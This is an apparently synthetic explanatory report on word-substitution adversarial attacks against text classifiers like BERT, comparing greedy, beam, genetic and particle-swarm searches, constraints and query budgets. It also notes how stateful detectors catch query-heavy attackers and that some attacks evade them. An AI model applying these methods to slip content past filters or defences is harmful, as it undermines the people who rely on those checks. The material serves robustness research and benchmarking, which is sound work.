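# Search algorithms and query budgets in word-substitution attacks on text classifiers

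## Word substitution as a search problem

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for film reviews, or topics for news stories. A word-substitution attack takes a text that the classifier labels correctly and replaces words with near-synonyms until the label changes, even though a human reader would still give the original label. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example and the classifier the victim model. They use these attacks to measure how fragile a classifier is or to collect examples for training a more robust one. Spammers could also use them to get messages past a filter.

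Changing a single word can reverse a classifier's prediction. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a sentiment classifier that labelled the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", the classifier labelled the review negative with 100% confidence.

An attacker cannot tell in advance that "spotless" will change the label, and "flawless" might not have changed it. One replacement is also often too few. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked a strong classifier on reviews of about 20 words and changed 16.7% of the words on average, or roughly three words per review. An attacker who cannot look inside the classifier has to send it altered texts and observe the outputs. Each input sent, together with the output returned, is a query. The attacker must find a combination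 of replacements that changes the label without using too many queries.

### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, an open-source Python library by Morris and colleagues for running such attacks, divides each attack into four parts. The *goal function* determines whether the attack has succeeded. For a classifier, the goal is usually to produce any wrong label, but sometimes a particular one; with only two classes, these goals are the same. The *transformation* proposes substitutes for a word. The *constraints* are tests that a changed text must pass, such as a minimum similarity to the original. The *search algorithm*, which TextAttack calls a "search method", selects which permitted texts to try, and in what order, until the attack meets its goal or runs out of options.

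TextFooler, the attack that produced the "spotless" example, has four parts. Its goal is to make the classifier give any wrong label. Its transformation replaces a word with one of up to 50 near neighbours in a space of word vectors. Its constraints require the substitute to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the whole text to stay close to the original according to a sentence encoder. This is a network that turns sentences into vectors so that a program can compare their meanings. The search algorithm ranks the words by importance and tries substitutes for them in that order. A researcher can change any one of these parts and keep the other three, but published comparisons have often changed several at once.

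*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a successful adversarial example. In its notation, F is the victim model, x is the original text and x' is the changed text. The goal function G and each constraint C_j return true or false. The changed text is a successful adversarial example if G(F, x') and every C_j(x, x') are true.

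They sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate a violation of each with a line of Shakespeare. Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" breaks the constraint on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks the constraint on grammar, and a string of misspellings breaks the constraint on overlap with the original characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but breaks the fourth constraint, because a reader would suspect tampering.

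All these tests stand in for a human judgement that the correct label has stayed the same, and they can be wrong. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, describe an attacker who changes "she" to "he" in a sentence given to a gender-identification model. The correct label changes along with the model's answer, so the attack is invalid however high its similarity score.

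### Where the substitutes come from

Counter-fitted embeddings, one of three sources of substitutes that recur in the research, are word vectors adjusted so that distance reflects synonymy. Ordinary word vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together, and these include antonyms. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) pull known synonyms together and push known antonyms apart, while changing the rest of the space as little as possible. Before the adjustment, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Afterwards they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The method can still produce unusable substitutes, such as "afford", which is a verb and cannot replace "expensive".

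WordNet is a lexical database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. HowNet labels more than a hundred thousand English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, which are minimal units of meaning. An attack can treat two words as interchangeable if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

The sources differ considerably in how many substitutes they offer. Zang and colleagues counted an average of 3.1 to 3.6 per word from WordNet, 3.3 to 3.4 from embeddings filtered by a language model, and 11 to 14 from HowNet. For "pie" in one review, WordNet had no synonyms, while HowNet supplied about sixty words, including "cheese", "ham" and "chocolate". Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate substitutes. They may well leave the review's sentiment unchanged, but they are other foods and hardly synonyms of "pie".

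### The size of the search space

The search space is the set of all changed texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, define it in those terms:

S(x) = { x' : the transformation can turn x into x', and C_j(x, x') is true for every j }

Its size follows from a short count. Take a text of W words in which every word has T substitutes. At each position the attacker can keep the original word or use one of the substitutes, which makes T + 1 options. The choices at different positions are independent, so there are (T + 1)^W combinations. One of them keeps every original word and is no change at all. That leaves

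(T + 1)^W − 1

changed texts. Where the number of substitutes varies, with T_i for the i-th word, the count is the product of all the (T_i + 1), minus 1. A word with no substitutes contributes a factor of 1. Both formulas count texts before any constraint on the whole text has thrown some of them out, so they give an upper limit.

For example, a review of 10 words with 3 substitutes each has 4^10 − 1 = 1,048,575 changed versions. Only 30 of these change a single word. Another 405 change exactly two words, since there are 45 pairs of positions and 9 ways to fill each pair, and 3,240 change exactly three. More than half of all the versions change seven or eight words. A constraint that allowed at most two changed words would reduce the search space to 435 versions.

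WordNet and the filtered embeddings supply about three substitutes per word. With 12, nearer to HowNet's average, the same ten-word review would have about 138 billion changed versions. Length matters even more, because the number of versions grows exponentially with it. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) calculated the number of permitted versions for film reviews of ordinary length, using up to eight neighbours per word. The median review had 10^31 and the largest 10^271. No attacker can try them all, so every practical search algorithm is a heuristic that samples a tiny part of the space and may miss an adversarial example that exists.

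### A score to guide the search

If a query told the attacker only whether the label had changed, most queries would teach very little. Many classifiers return more than a label. They give a probability for each class, and a search can use that number to tell a promising change from a useless one. Yoo and colleagues score each changed text by

score(x') = 1 − F_y(x')

where y is the true class of the original text and F_y(x') is the probability that the victim gives to that class for the changed text. The higher the score, the less confident the victim is in the right answer.

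In the toy case, with invented numbers, the victim might give the original review a 0.95 probability of being positive, so its score is 0.05. The attacker tries the three substitutes for one word and gets back probabilities of 0.94, 0.80 and 0.97, which correspond to scores of 0.06, 0.20 and 0.03. All three texts are still labelled positive, but the second substitute has raised the score the most, so the attacker keeps it and turns to another word. The best substitute for that word raises the score to 0.41, and a third replacement raises it to 0.58. With two classes, the label flips once the score passes 0.5, so the search stops after three replacements and a few queries for each.

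With more than two classes, the score at which the label changes can vary. The label changes when another class becomes more probable than the true one, and with three classes that can happen at any score between one half and two thirds. Below one half, the true class still has most of the probability, so it remains the predicted label. Above two thirds, it has less than a third of the probability, so some other class must have more.

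The score that guides the search can be misleading. The replacement that scores best alone may combine poorly with the next one, and two replacements that would flip the label together may each have almost no effect separately. Search algorithms differ mainly in how many extra queries they use to guard against this.

### What the victim returns

The kind of output a query returns determines which searches are possible. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute directly how each input word affects the output. Owners of commercial language services rarely share their models' parameters, which is why *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) treats query-only (*black-box*) attacks as more realistic. In a black-box attack, *score access* means the victim model returns class probabilities, and *label-only access* means it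 returns only its top label.

The scoring function needs score access. With label-only access, the victim could label all 30 one-word changes in the toy case "positive", leaving the attacker no way to rank them. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) argue that an attacker cannot realistically count on seeing confidence scores, and that a search guided by probabilities fails without them. Their method therefore starts from a text that already fools the victim and works back towards the original. Most of the comparisons between search algorithms nevertheless assume score access.

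### Measures, victims and datasets

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked texts for which the search finds an allowed change that alters the victim's answer. Experimenters normally attack only texts that the victim classified correctly, since the others are already misclassified. Some papers instead report accuracy before and after the attack, from which the success rate can be calculated. Jin and colleagues lowered one victim's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, so the attack flipped 1 − 11.5/86.0, or about 87%, of the texts the victim had classified correctly.

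The *perturbation rate* is the percentage of words in a text that the attack changed. For the "spotless" review it is 20%, or one word in five. Many experiments set a maximum rate. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which introduced an early and much-copied attack, allowed 20% on long film reviews and 25% on much shorter sentences, and counted anything above the maximum as a failure. A maximum rate restricts attacks on short texts most. At 25%, an attack can change only two words in an eight-word sentence.

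This report measures a search's efficiency by the number of queries it makes per text. A *query budget* is the maximum number of queries the attacker may make for one text. TextAttack stores the victim model's outputs, so a search that reaches the same text twice need not repeat the query.

The victim model is often an LSTM or BERT. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary of what it has read. BERT is a transformer that its developers trained on a large body of general text and that users fine-tune for a particular task. Its base version has 110 million parameters, very few by present standards.

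The datasets vary mainly in length:

- Yelp consists of customer reviews, positive or negative, with an average of 152 words.
- MR (Movie Reviews) has the same two classes and averages 20 words.
- IMDB is also film reviews, but whole ones, of about 215 words.
- AG News sorts news items of about 43 words into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology.
- SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither; attacks usually change only the second sentence, which averages 8 words.

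### Why queries count

The most obvious reason to limit queries is money. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) puts the price of one adversarial example on Google's cloud service at 50 cents to a dollar, assuming 1,000 queries of 500 characters. At that rate, trying every version in the toy case would cost between $500 and $1,050 for a single ten-word review. On a service that limits calls per minute, more queries also mean a longer wait.

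Sending many queries can also expose the attacker. *Stateful* defences record past inputs and look for suspiciously similar ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced this idea, along with a method for evading it. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) tested a faster version against attacks that needed thousands of queries, and it detected most of them within the first two to six. Those experiments used images, and the team left text for later work. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) points out that some attacks evade Blacklight, and that innocent sequences, such as stills from a security camera, can trigger false alarms in this kind of system. Still, a word-substitution search sends many texts that differ by only a word or two, which is the pattern these systems look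 for. A text detector as quick as Blacklight would catch the attacker in the toy case before they had tried all 30 one-word changes.

Query counts also matter to defenders. In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model during training and trains it on the resulting examples, generating new ones as the model changes. Jin and colleagues needed an average of 357 queries per text against BERT on AG News, which has 120,000 training texts. Attacking each of them once would take about 43 million queries, and the developer would have to repeat this each time the examples were renewed. These queries don't always make the model more robust. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial examples to a training set and found no gain in robustness. Morris and colleagues, in the TextAttack paper, raised an LSTM's accuracy under TextFooler's attack from 2% to 30% by training against that attack,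 but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 77% to 62%.

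## Holding the search space fixed

Researchers who propose a new search algorithm usually test it inside a complete new attack, with its own source of substitutes and its own constraints. If the new attack succeeds more often than an older one, the algorithm may be better at finding adversarial examples, or the search space may contain more of them. Yoo and colleagues found this problem in many papers. They credit two teams, including Zang and colleagues, with comparing searches in the same space, but each team covered only a few algorithms.

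Loosening a constraint can raise the success rate without any change to the search. Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on MR with and without its sentence-encoder test. Without the test, the success rate rose from about 87% to 93% and the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131, but the substitutes got worse. In a review that called some animated faces "very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the test was on and with "diction" when it was off. Anyone who dropped this test while introducing a new search could mistakenly credit the search with both improvements.

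Yoo and colleagues single out one comparison as an especially severe case of unequal search spaces. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) compared an attack based on random sampling with the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. On IMDB, both succeeded on 98.7% of texts, and the sampling attack needed slightly fewer queries (1,372 versus 1,428). Yoo and colleagues object that, unlike the genetic attack, the sampling attack had no constraint to preserve the text's meaning. They could not replicate the sampling attack's results and left it out of their own benchmark.

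### TextFooler against the genetic attack

Jin and colleagues also compared TextFooler with the genetic attack, which keeps 60 altered texts at a time and repeatedly changes and recombines them. TextFooler's single pass down a ranked list of words is much simpler. On IMDB, TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of texts and the genetic attack on 97.0%. On SNLI, TextFooler succeeded on 95.8% and the genetic attack on 70.0%. TextFooler also changed fewer words on both datasets.

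The genetic attack's figures are those Alzantot and colleagues published, and the two teams set up their attacks very differently. The simple search's better figures therefore may not mean that it is better than the more elaborate genetic search.

TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours for each word, while the genetic attack takes eight and keeps the four that a language model rates as the best fit for the surrounding words. The genetic attack also has a maximum perturbation rate, which allows only two changes in an eight-word SNLI sentence. If each word has four substitutes, the attack can choose from 8 × 4 = 32 versions with one changed word and 28 × 16 = 448 with two, or 480 in total. TextFooler has no maximum rate, so it can choose from up to 51^8 − 1 versions of the same sentence, about 46 trillion, before its constraints remove any.

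The two attacks also differed in how similar a substitute had to be to the original word. Morris and colleagues put the minimum cosine similarity between the two word vectors at 0.5 for TextFooler and 0.75 for the genetic attack. Neither number matches the original papers. Jin and colleagues give 0.7, but according to a comment in TextAttack's source code, the code they released used 0.5. Alzantot and colleagues instead give a maximum distance of 0.5. For word vectors u and v of length 1, at an angle θ to each other, the two measures are related by

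‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

A squared distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.75, and TextAttack's version of the genetic attack applies the limit to the squared distance. The original paper describes a limit on the distance itself, which would make the minimum similarity 0.875. Under either limit, TextFooler could use many substitutes that the genetic attack rejected.

The remaining constraints differed in what they checked. The genetic attack's language model checks whether a word fits its context, which is weak evidence that the text has kept its meaning. TextFooler's sentence encoder does check meaning, but only loosely. In TextAttack's reconstruction, the encoder compares each new version with the version before it, so small shifts can add up over several replacements, and texts of fewer than 15 words skip the check. An error in the original code made the check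 stricter than intended. Jin and colleagues forgot to divide an angle by π, which turned a nominal threshold of 0.5 into 0.84 on the intended scale.

TextFooler's constraints were looser than the genetic attack's in some respects, but not in all. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, a difference that Morris and colleagues tentatively attribute to the sentence encoder. Both averages were below 4, the minimum the researchers had proposed. TextFooler did worse on grammar. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original text in 50% of TextFooler's examples, compared with 32% of the genetic attack's.

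On SNLI, Alzantot and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it turned "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, whereas TextFooler could aim for any wrong label. The two teams also attacked different SNLI classifiers. Any of these differences could explain the 26-point gap on that dataset, so the gap is almost no evidence about the search algorithms.

### The swap experiment

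Running both attacks in the same software does not solve the problem if each keeps its own constraints. In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler and a faster version of the genetic attack against BERT on MR. The faster version had an even stricter language-model test, and they expected its success rate to be lower than the original's. TextFooler succeeded on 88.7% of texts and the genetic attack on 40.7%.

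In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints. They attacked BERT on 1,000 texts from MR under two settings. The loose setting used TextFooler's constraints. The strict setting required a similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its substitute and at least 0.98 between the original and altered texts, and it allowed no new grammatical errors.

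Both strict thresholds were based on human judgements. For the word threshold, people judged whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. For the text threshold, raters judged examples generated at five levels from 0.95 to 0.99, with 100 examples per level and ten ratings for each example. At 0.98, the raters agreed on average that the changes had preserved the meaning. The strict setting used a different sentence encoder from TextFooler's, so the two text thresholds are not on the same scale.

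| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | TextFooler's greedy search | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| Loose | Genetic algorithm | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Strict | TextFooler's greedy search | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic algorithm | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic algorithm did slightly better than the greedy search in both settings, the opposite of what the original comparison had suggested. Its success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher under the loose constraints and 1.4 points higher under the strict ones. Tightening the constraints had at least twenty times the effect of changing the search algorithm, lowering the success rate by 80.5 points for the greedy search and 83.0 points for the genetic algorithm.

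The search effect looks more important as a share of the failures. Under the loose constraints, the greedy search failed on 8.9% of texts and the genetic algorithm on 5.0%, which is 44% fewer. But this 3.9-point difference is hard to rely on, because elsewhere the same paper reports TextFooler's success rate against BERT on MR as 86.6%, not 91.1%, an unexplained discrepancy of 4.5 points. Under the strict constraints, the gap between the searches is only about 14 texts in 1,000. The effect of the constraints is far too large for such problems to matter.

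The genetic algorithm needed 42 times as many queries as the greedy search to gain its small advantage under the loose constraints, and 164 times as many under the strict ones. The greedy search used fewer queries when the constraints were tighter because it had fewer permitted substitutes to try for each word. The genetic algorithm used more, probably because it kept producing new generations for the many texts on which it never succeeded.

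The strict constraints also reduced the success rate of TextFooler's search on other datasets, from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI. When Morris and colleagues removed the strict constraints one at a time on MR, the success rate rose from 10.6% to 11.6% without the grammar check, to 28.7% without the sentence encoder and to 52.9% without the minimum word similarity. The original TextFooler and genetic attacks had differed on minimum word similarity, the constraint whose removal raised the success rate most.

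Some of the successes under loose constraints are not real adversarial examples. In a review that called a film "hardly memorable", TextFooler changed the phrase to "just memorable", and the victim's prediction changed from negative to positive. A human reader might well change their answer too. TextFooler's list of words it may not replace includes "not" and "never" but not "hardly". Under the strict constraints, the search found no permitted change to this review that changed the victim's prediction.

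### How TextAttack separates the parts

TextAttack made the swap easy because it keeps the constraints outside the search. The library filters the candidates itself, as TextAttack's *Attack API Reference* explains, and every search repeats the same few steps:

1. It passes its current text to the library.
2. The library applies the transformation and discards every candidate that fails a constraint.
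3. The search receives the remaining candidates and sends those it wants to test to the goal function, which queries the victim and returns a score for each.
4. The search uses the scores to choose which text or texts to change next.

A greedy search and a beam search can therefore explore the same space, although neither contains code for checking similarity or grammar.

The library also includes ready-made "recipes", which reconstruct published attacks. The original paper had 16, and the documentation now lists 24. Each recipe keeps the original attack's constraints, so two recipes can differ in search space as well as search algorithm. TextFooler's recipe has two similarity tests, while the recipe for the particle-swarm attack of Zang and colleagues has none and relies on HowNet to supply suitable words. For this reason, TextAttack's developers advise against comparing the recipes directly.

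Keeping the filter outside the search was not enough for the population-based searches, because these algorithms create some texts without going through the filter. In crossover, the genetic algorithm builds a child text from two altered parent texts by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the minimum text similarity is 0.9 and that two parents score 0.93 and 0.92, each with two changed words at different positions. The child may inherit all four changes and score 0.87, which puts it outside the search space even though each replacement is acceptable separately. Particle-swarm search has the same weakness, because it copies words into a text from the best texts found so far.

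The original versions of both algorithms did not check the texts that these steps produced, so in a comparison they could have succeeded with texts that a greedy search was not allowed to use. Yoo and colleagues therefore added a check after each crossover. If a child breaks a constraint, the genetic algorithm retries the crossover up to 20 times. If every retry fails, it uses one of the parents, chosen at random. TextAttack's particle-swarm search has a similar check, also with 20 retries, and keeps the text from before the move if they all fail.

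The checks use no queries, since the constraints do not involve the victim model, but they change the algorithms. If the constraints are so strict that most crossovers fail, many children will be copies of their parents and the search will explore less of the space. A crossover designed with the constraints in mind might do better.

### The design of the benchmark

The swap experiment compared two searches on one dataset with one victim. Yoo and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that experiment, extended the idea to ten search variants, including greedy, beam, word-importance, genetic and particle-swarm searches. They ran all of them in three search spaces:

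| Source of substitutes | Word-level constraints | Whole-text constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | Cosine similarity of at least 0.9; same part of speech | BERTScore of at least 0.9 |
| HowNet | Same part of speech | BERTScore of at least 0.9 |
| WordNet | Same part of speech | Sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9 |

BERTScore measures how closely the words of two texts match, using the vectors that BERT computes for each word in context. The sentence encoder is the one that TextFooler uses. Yoo and colleagues applied the word-similarity test only to the embedding space, because some HowNet and WordNet substitutes may have no word vector and because they assumed that substitutes from these curated sources were already close in meaning.

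In every space, a search could change each word at most once, which prevented it from drifting from one near-synonym to the next. It could not change stop words (common function words such as "the"). The goal was always to make the classifier output any wrong label, and every search used the same score.

The victim models were BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. The team tested each of these five model-dataset pairs in three search spaces, for a total of 15 combinations. They attacked 1,000 texts from Yelp, 1,000 from SNLI and 500 from MR. With 500 texts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Comparisons between search algorithms are more precise because all of them attack the same texts, but small gaps on MR still deserve caution.

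Yoo and colleagues recorded each search's success rate and average number of queries. They also measured the quality of the adversarial examples by the perturbation rate, the similarity to the original and the change in the text's predictability under a language model. They compared quality only on texts that every search had attacked successfully. Harder texts tend to need more changes, so a search that also succeeded on them could otherwise have looked worse.

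Within any one of the 15 combinations, the searches share the victim, the texts, the substitutes and the constraints, so differences in success rate must come from the search or from chance. Between spaces, the substitutes and the constraints change together, so either could also contribute to a difference. A threshold of 0.9 does not mean the same thing everywhere. The sentence-encoder similarity is based on the angle between two vectors, and a value of 0.9 allows an angle of up to 18 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Only the word-level threshold matches one that Morris and colleagues derived from human ratings.

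Yoo and colleagues did not vary the thresholds, so the benchmark cannot show whether the ranking of the searches depends on strictness. It may. In the swap experiment, the genetic algorithm's advantage shrank from 3.9 to 1.4 points as the constraints tightened. Later, *Don't Search for a Search Method*, by Berger, Riezler and colleagues, compared a search based on numerical optimization with the benchmark's results. It found no improvement under constraints, but approximate gradients helped slightly without them, when the search spaces were larger.

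Another limitation is that Yoo and colleagues ran the genetic and particle-swarm algorithms only with the settings from the original papers, a population of 60 and at most 20 iterations, although they tried beam search with two beam widths. Zang and colleagues had tuned other particle-swarm settings on a different sentiment dataset. Retuning for the new search spaces might have improved either algorithm, so a poor result in the benchmark is stronger evidence against these settings than against population-based search in general.

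All the texts were in English, and the tasks were sentiment classification and entailment. TextAttack has since added recipes for French, Spanish and Chinese, but all three use a greedy search with word importance ranking, so they don't compare search algorithms in those languages.

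## Greedy and beam search

Greedy search is the simplest algorithm in the benchmark, and beam search extends it by following several partly changed texts at once. Both need access to the classifier's scores. Neither uses randomness, so a second run on the same text gives the same result.

### Greedy search

Greedy search works in rounds and changes one more word in each:

1. Start with the original text as the current text.
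2. Generate every permitted version of the current text that changes one further word, trying each substitute at each position.
3. Send all these versions to the victim and score them.
4. Make the version with the highest score the new current text. If the victim mislabels it, stop.
5. Otherwise, return to step 2. The search fails when no permitted change remains.

In the toy case of a ten-word review with three substitutes per word, the first round takes 30 queries. Since each word can change only once, the second round has nine words to work on and takes 27 queries. A search that never succeeds goes on until it has changed every word, which takes

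30 + 27 + 24 + … + 3 = 165 queries

That is about one query for every 6,400 versions in the search space. For W words with T substitutes each, the worst case is T × W(W + 1)/2 queries. Yoo and colleagues write this as O(W²T), so doubling the length of a long text roughly quadruples the worst-case number of queries.

A successful search stops earlier, so if three replacements are enough, greedy search needs 30 + 27 + 24 = 81 queries in the toy case. If every text needed exactly three replacements, the number of queries would grow only in proportion to the text's length. It grows with the square of the length when longer texts need more replacements or when the search fails.

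In the pseudocode that Yoo and colleagues give, the search accepts the best new version even if it scores lower than the current text, so it never stops for lack of progress. It also checks only the highest-scoring version for a changed label, which can make it miss a successful attack when there are three classes, as in SNLI. Suppose the victim gives one version probabilities of 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of the others. That version scores 0.60, but its label has not changed. Another version might get 0.45 for the true class and 0.50 for a wrong one. Its label has changed, but the search doesn't check it because it scores only 0.55.

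### Beam search

Beam search follows the same steps but keeps the b highest-scoring versions after each round instead of one. The number b is the beam width, and greedy search is beam search with a width of 1. In the next round, the algorithm tries every further change to each of the b texts, pools the results and again keeps the best b. These may all come from the same text from the previous round.

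The first round of the toy case still takes 30 queries, since there is only one text to change. Each later round takes up to b times as many as greedy search, so the worst case is 30 + 135b queries: 570 for a width of 4 and 1,110 for a width of 8. The general formula is

T × W + b × T × W(W − 1)/2

which is of order bW²T. This is an upper limit, because different routes can lead to the same text. Changing the second word and then the fifth gives the same result as changing the fifth and then the second, and TextAttack's stored outputs save the repeated query.

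The extra queries can help when two changes work only in combination. In the two-word review "great fun", for example, "great" has two substitutes and "fun" has one. The scores are invented, and the label flips when the score exceeds 0.5.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| great fun (original) | 0.05 |
| terrific fun | 0.30 |
| tremendous fun | 0.20 |
| great entertainment | 0.10 |
| terrific entertainment | 0.35 |
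| tremendous entertainment | 0.60 |

Greedy search tries the three one-word changes and keeps "terrific fun". It cannot change "terrific" again, so it can only try "terrific entertainment", which scores 0.35, and the search fails. A beam of width 2 also keeps "tremendous fun" and finds the adversarial example in the next round.

A beam helps only if a useful first step ranks among the best b. In the toy case, two substitutes that had no effect separately might rank 29th and 30th in the first round, and even a beam of width 8 would drop both. The search might still reach the pair later, after changing other words, unless it had already replaced one of the two words with a different substitute. A wider beam can even miss an example that greedy search finds, because texts derived from another candidate can push the greedy choice out of the beam.

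### What a wider beam gains

Yoo and colleagues tested beam widths of 1, 4 and 8. The table gives each width's success rate against BERT on two datasets, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Dataset | Substitutes | Width 1 (greedy) | Width 4 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Embeddings | 39.5% (810) | 42.0% (2,857) | 42.7% (5,546) |
| Yelp | HowNet | 93.2% (3,668) | 95.0% (10,766) | 95.6% (19,810) |
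| Yelp | WordNet | 63.2% (1,480) | 65.9% (5,033) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| MR | Embeddings | 20.6% (35) | 21.4% (95) | 21.8% (175) |
| MR | HowNet | 78.6% (214) | 80.6% (392) | 81.2% (632) |
| MR | WordNet | 59.4% (69) | 64.6% (170) | 65.8% (303) |

On Yelp with embedding substitutes, widening the beam from 1 to 4 fooled BERT on 25 more texts in 1,000 but took 3.5 times as many queries. Widening it from 4 to 8 nearly doubled the queries and fooled BERT on only seven more. These query counts are averages over successful attacks, so they exclude failed searches, which ran to the end.

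On short texts, a wider beam still multiplies the number of queries, but that number is small to begin with. With WordNet substitutes on MR, a width of 8 raised the success rate by 6.4 points, the largest gain in the table, and needed 303 queries. Greedy search on Yelp needed more than 303 in every search space. On SNLI, where the texts are shorter still, a width of 4 needed 12 queries with embedding substitutes, compared with 7 for greedy search, and raised the success rate by 0.3 points. With HowNet, it needed 97 queries, compared with 77, for a gain of 1.9 points. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two.

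The multiplier is also smaller on short texts. With embedding substitutes, a beam of width 8 used 6.8 times as many queries as greedy search on Yelp and 5 times as many on MR. The first round uses the same number of queries at every width, and it makes up more of the total when the search ends quickly. If an attack on the toy review succeeds in the second round, greedy search has used 57 queries and a beam of width 8 at most 246, or 4.3 times as many. If it succeeds in the third round, the figures are 81 and at most 438, or 5.4 times as many.

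### When greedy choices are nearly optimal

Greedy search would lose little if replacements had diminishing returns, so that each change added less to the score the more words the attacker had already changed. The mathematical name for this property is submodularity. Let f(S) be the highest score that an attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in the set S. Then f is submodular if, for every pair of sets A ⊆ B and every position i outside B,

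f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)

The phrase "great fun" breaks this rule. If "great" has to stay, letting the attacker change "fun" raises the best score from 0.05 to 0.10, a gain of 0.05. If the attacker may also change "great", letting them change "fun" raises the best score from 0.30 to 0.60, a gain of 0.30.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applies a standard guarantee for submodular functions to text attacks. If f is submodular and the attacker may change k words, an algorithm that repeatedly adds the position with the largest gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible rise in the score.

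The proof bounds the gap between the current score and the best score that k positions allow. Adding all k positions in the best set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it when added alone, and the greedy choice is at least as good as that one. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, the fraction of the original gap that remains is at most (1 − 1/k)^k, which is never more than 1/e.

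This does not guarantee a successful attack. If the best five replacements would raise the score by 0.60, from 0.05 to 0.65, greedy search is guaranteed a rise of only 0.38, to 0.43, which would not change the label. The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm can find f(S) itself, which may require revising earlier substitutes. The benchmark's greedy search never revises a substitute once chosen, which is why it got stuck on "terrific".

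Lei and colleagues prove submodularity only for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network that scans text in short, non-overlapping windows. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and an activation function that rises more and more slowly as its input grows. The LSTM and BERT victims in the benchmark are far more complicated than either. For classifiers in general, they show that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They also compare one-at-a-time greedy search with an attack that replaces up to five words jointly. The joint attack did better, but they attribute part of the difference to noise from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random.

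Yoo and colleagues conjecture that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular. They say their findings suggest this and refer to their discussion section, which never mentions submodularity. The small gains from wider beams fit the conjecture, but the gains would also be small if the changes that greedy search misses ranked too low in the early rounds for a beam of width 8 to keep them. Both searches certainly missed some adversarial examples. On Yelp with embedding substitutes, particle-swarm search fooled BERT on 47.2% of texts, so greedy search missed an existing adversarial example for at least 77 texts in 1,000, and the beam of width 8 for at least 45.

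On Yelp and MR, where the benchmark includes both kinds of victim, widening the beam from 1 to 8 gained more against BERT than against the LSTM in all six comparisons. With embedding substitutes on Yelp, for example, the gain was 3.2 points against BERT and 0.5 against the LSTM. These results don't suggest that diminishing returns are more typical of transformers, since greedy search would then be expected to lose less against BERT.

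### BeamAttack

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) uses much wider beams and extends an earlier attack, also called BeamAttack. The victims were a bidirectional LSTM, BERT, and a version of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) that its developers had trained on adversarial examples. Each victim was attacked on five tasks: detecting biased news, propaganda, false claims, rumours and COVID-19 misinformation.

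BeamAttack ranks the words by importance and works down the list, instead of trying every position in each round. For each text in the beam, a language model proposes substitutes that fit the gap left by the next word, and the attack can also delete the word or leave it unchanged. With a beam width of 60 and 80 proposals per text, the widest setting in Fazla and colleagues' main results, one round can take 4,800 queries. The search usually continues until it has at least ten texts that fool the victim, then returns the one that scores closest in meaning to the original on an automatic measure.

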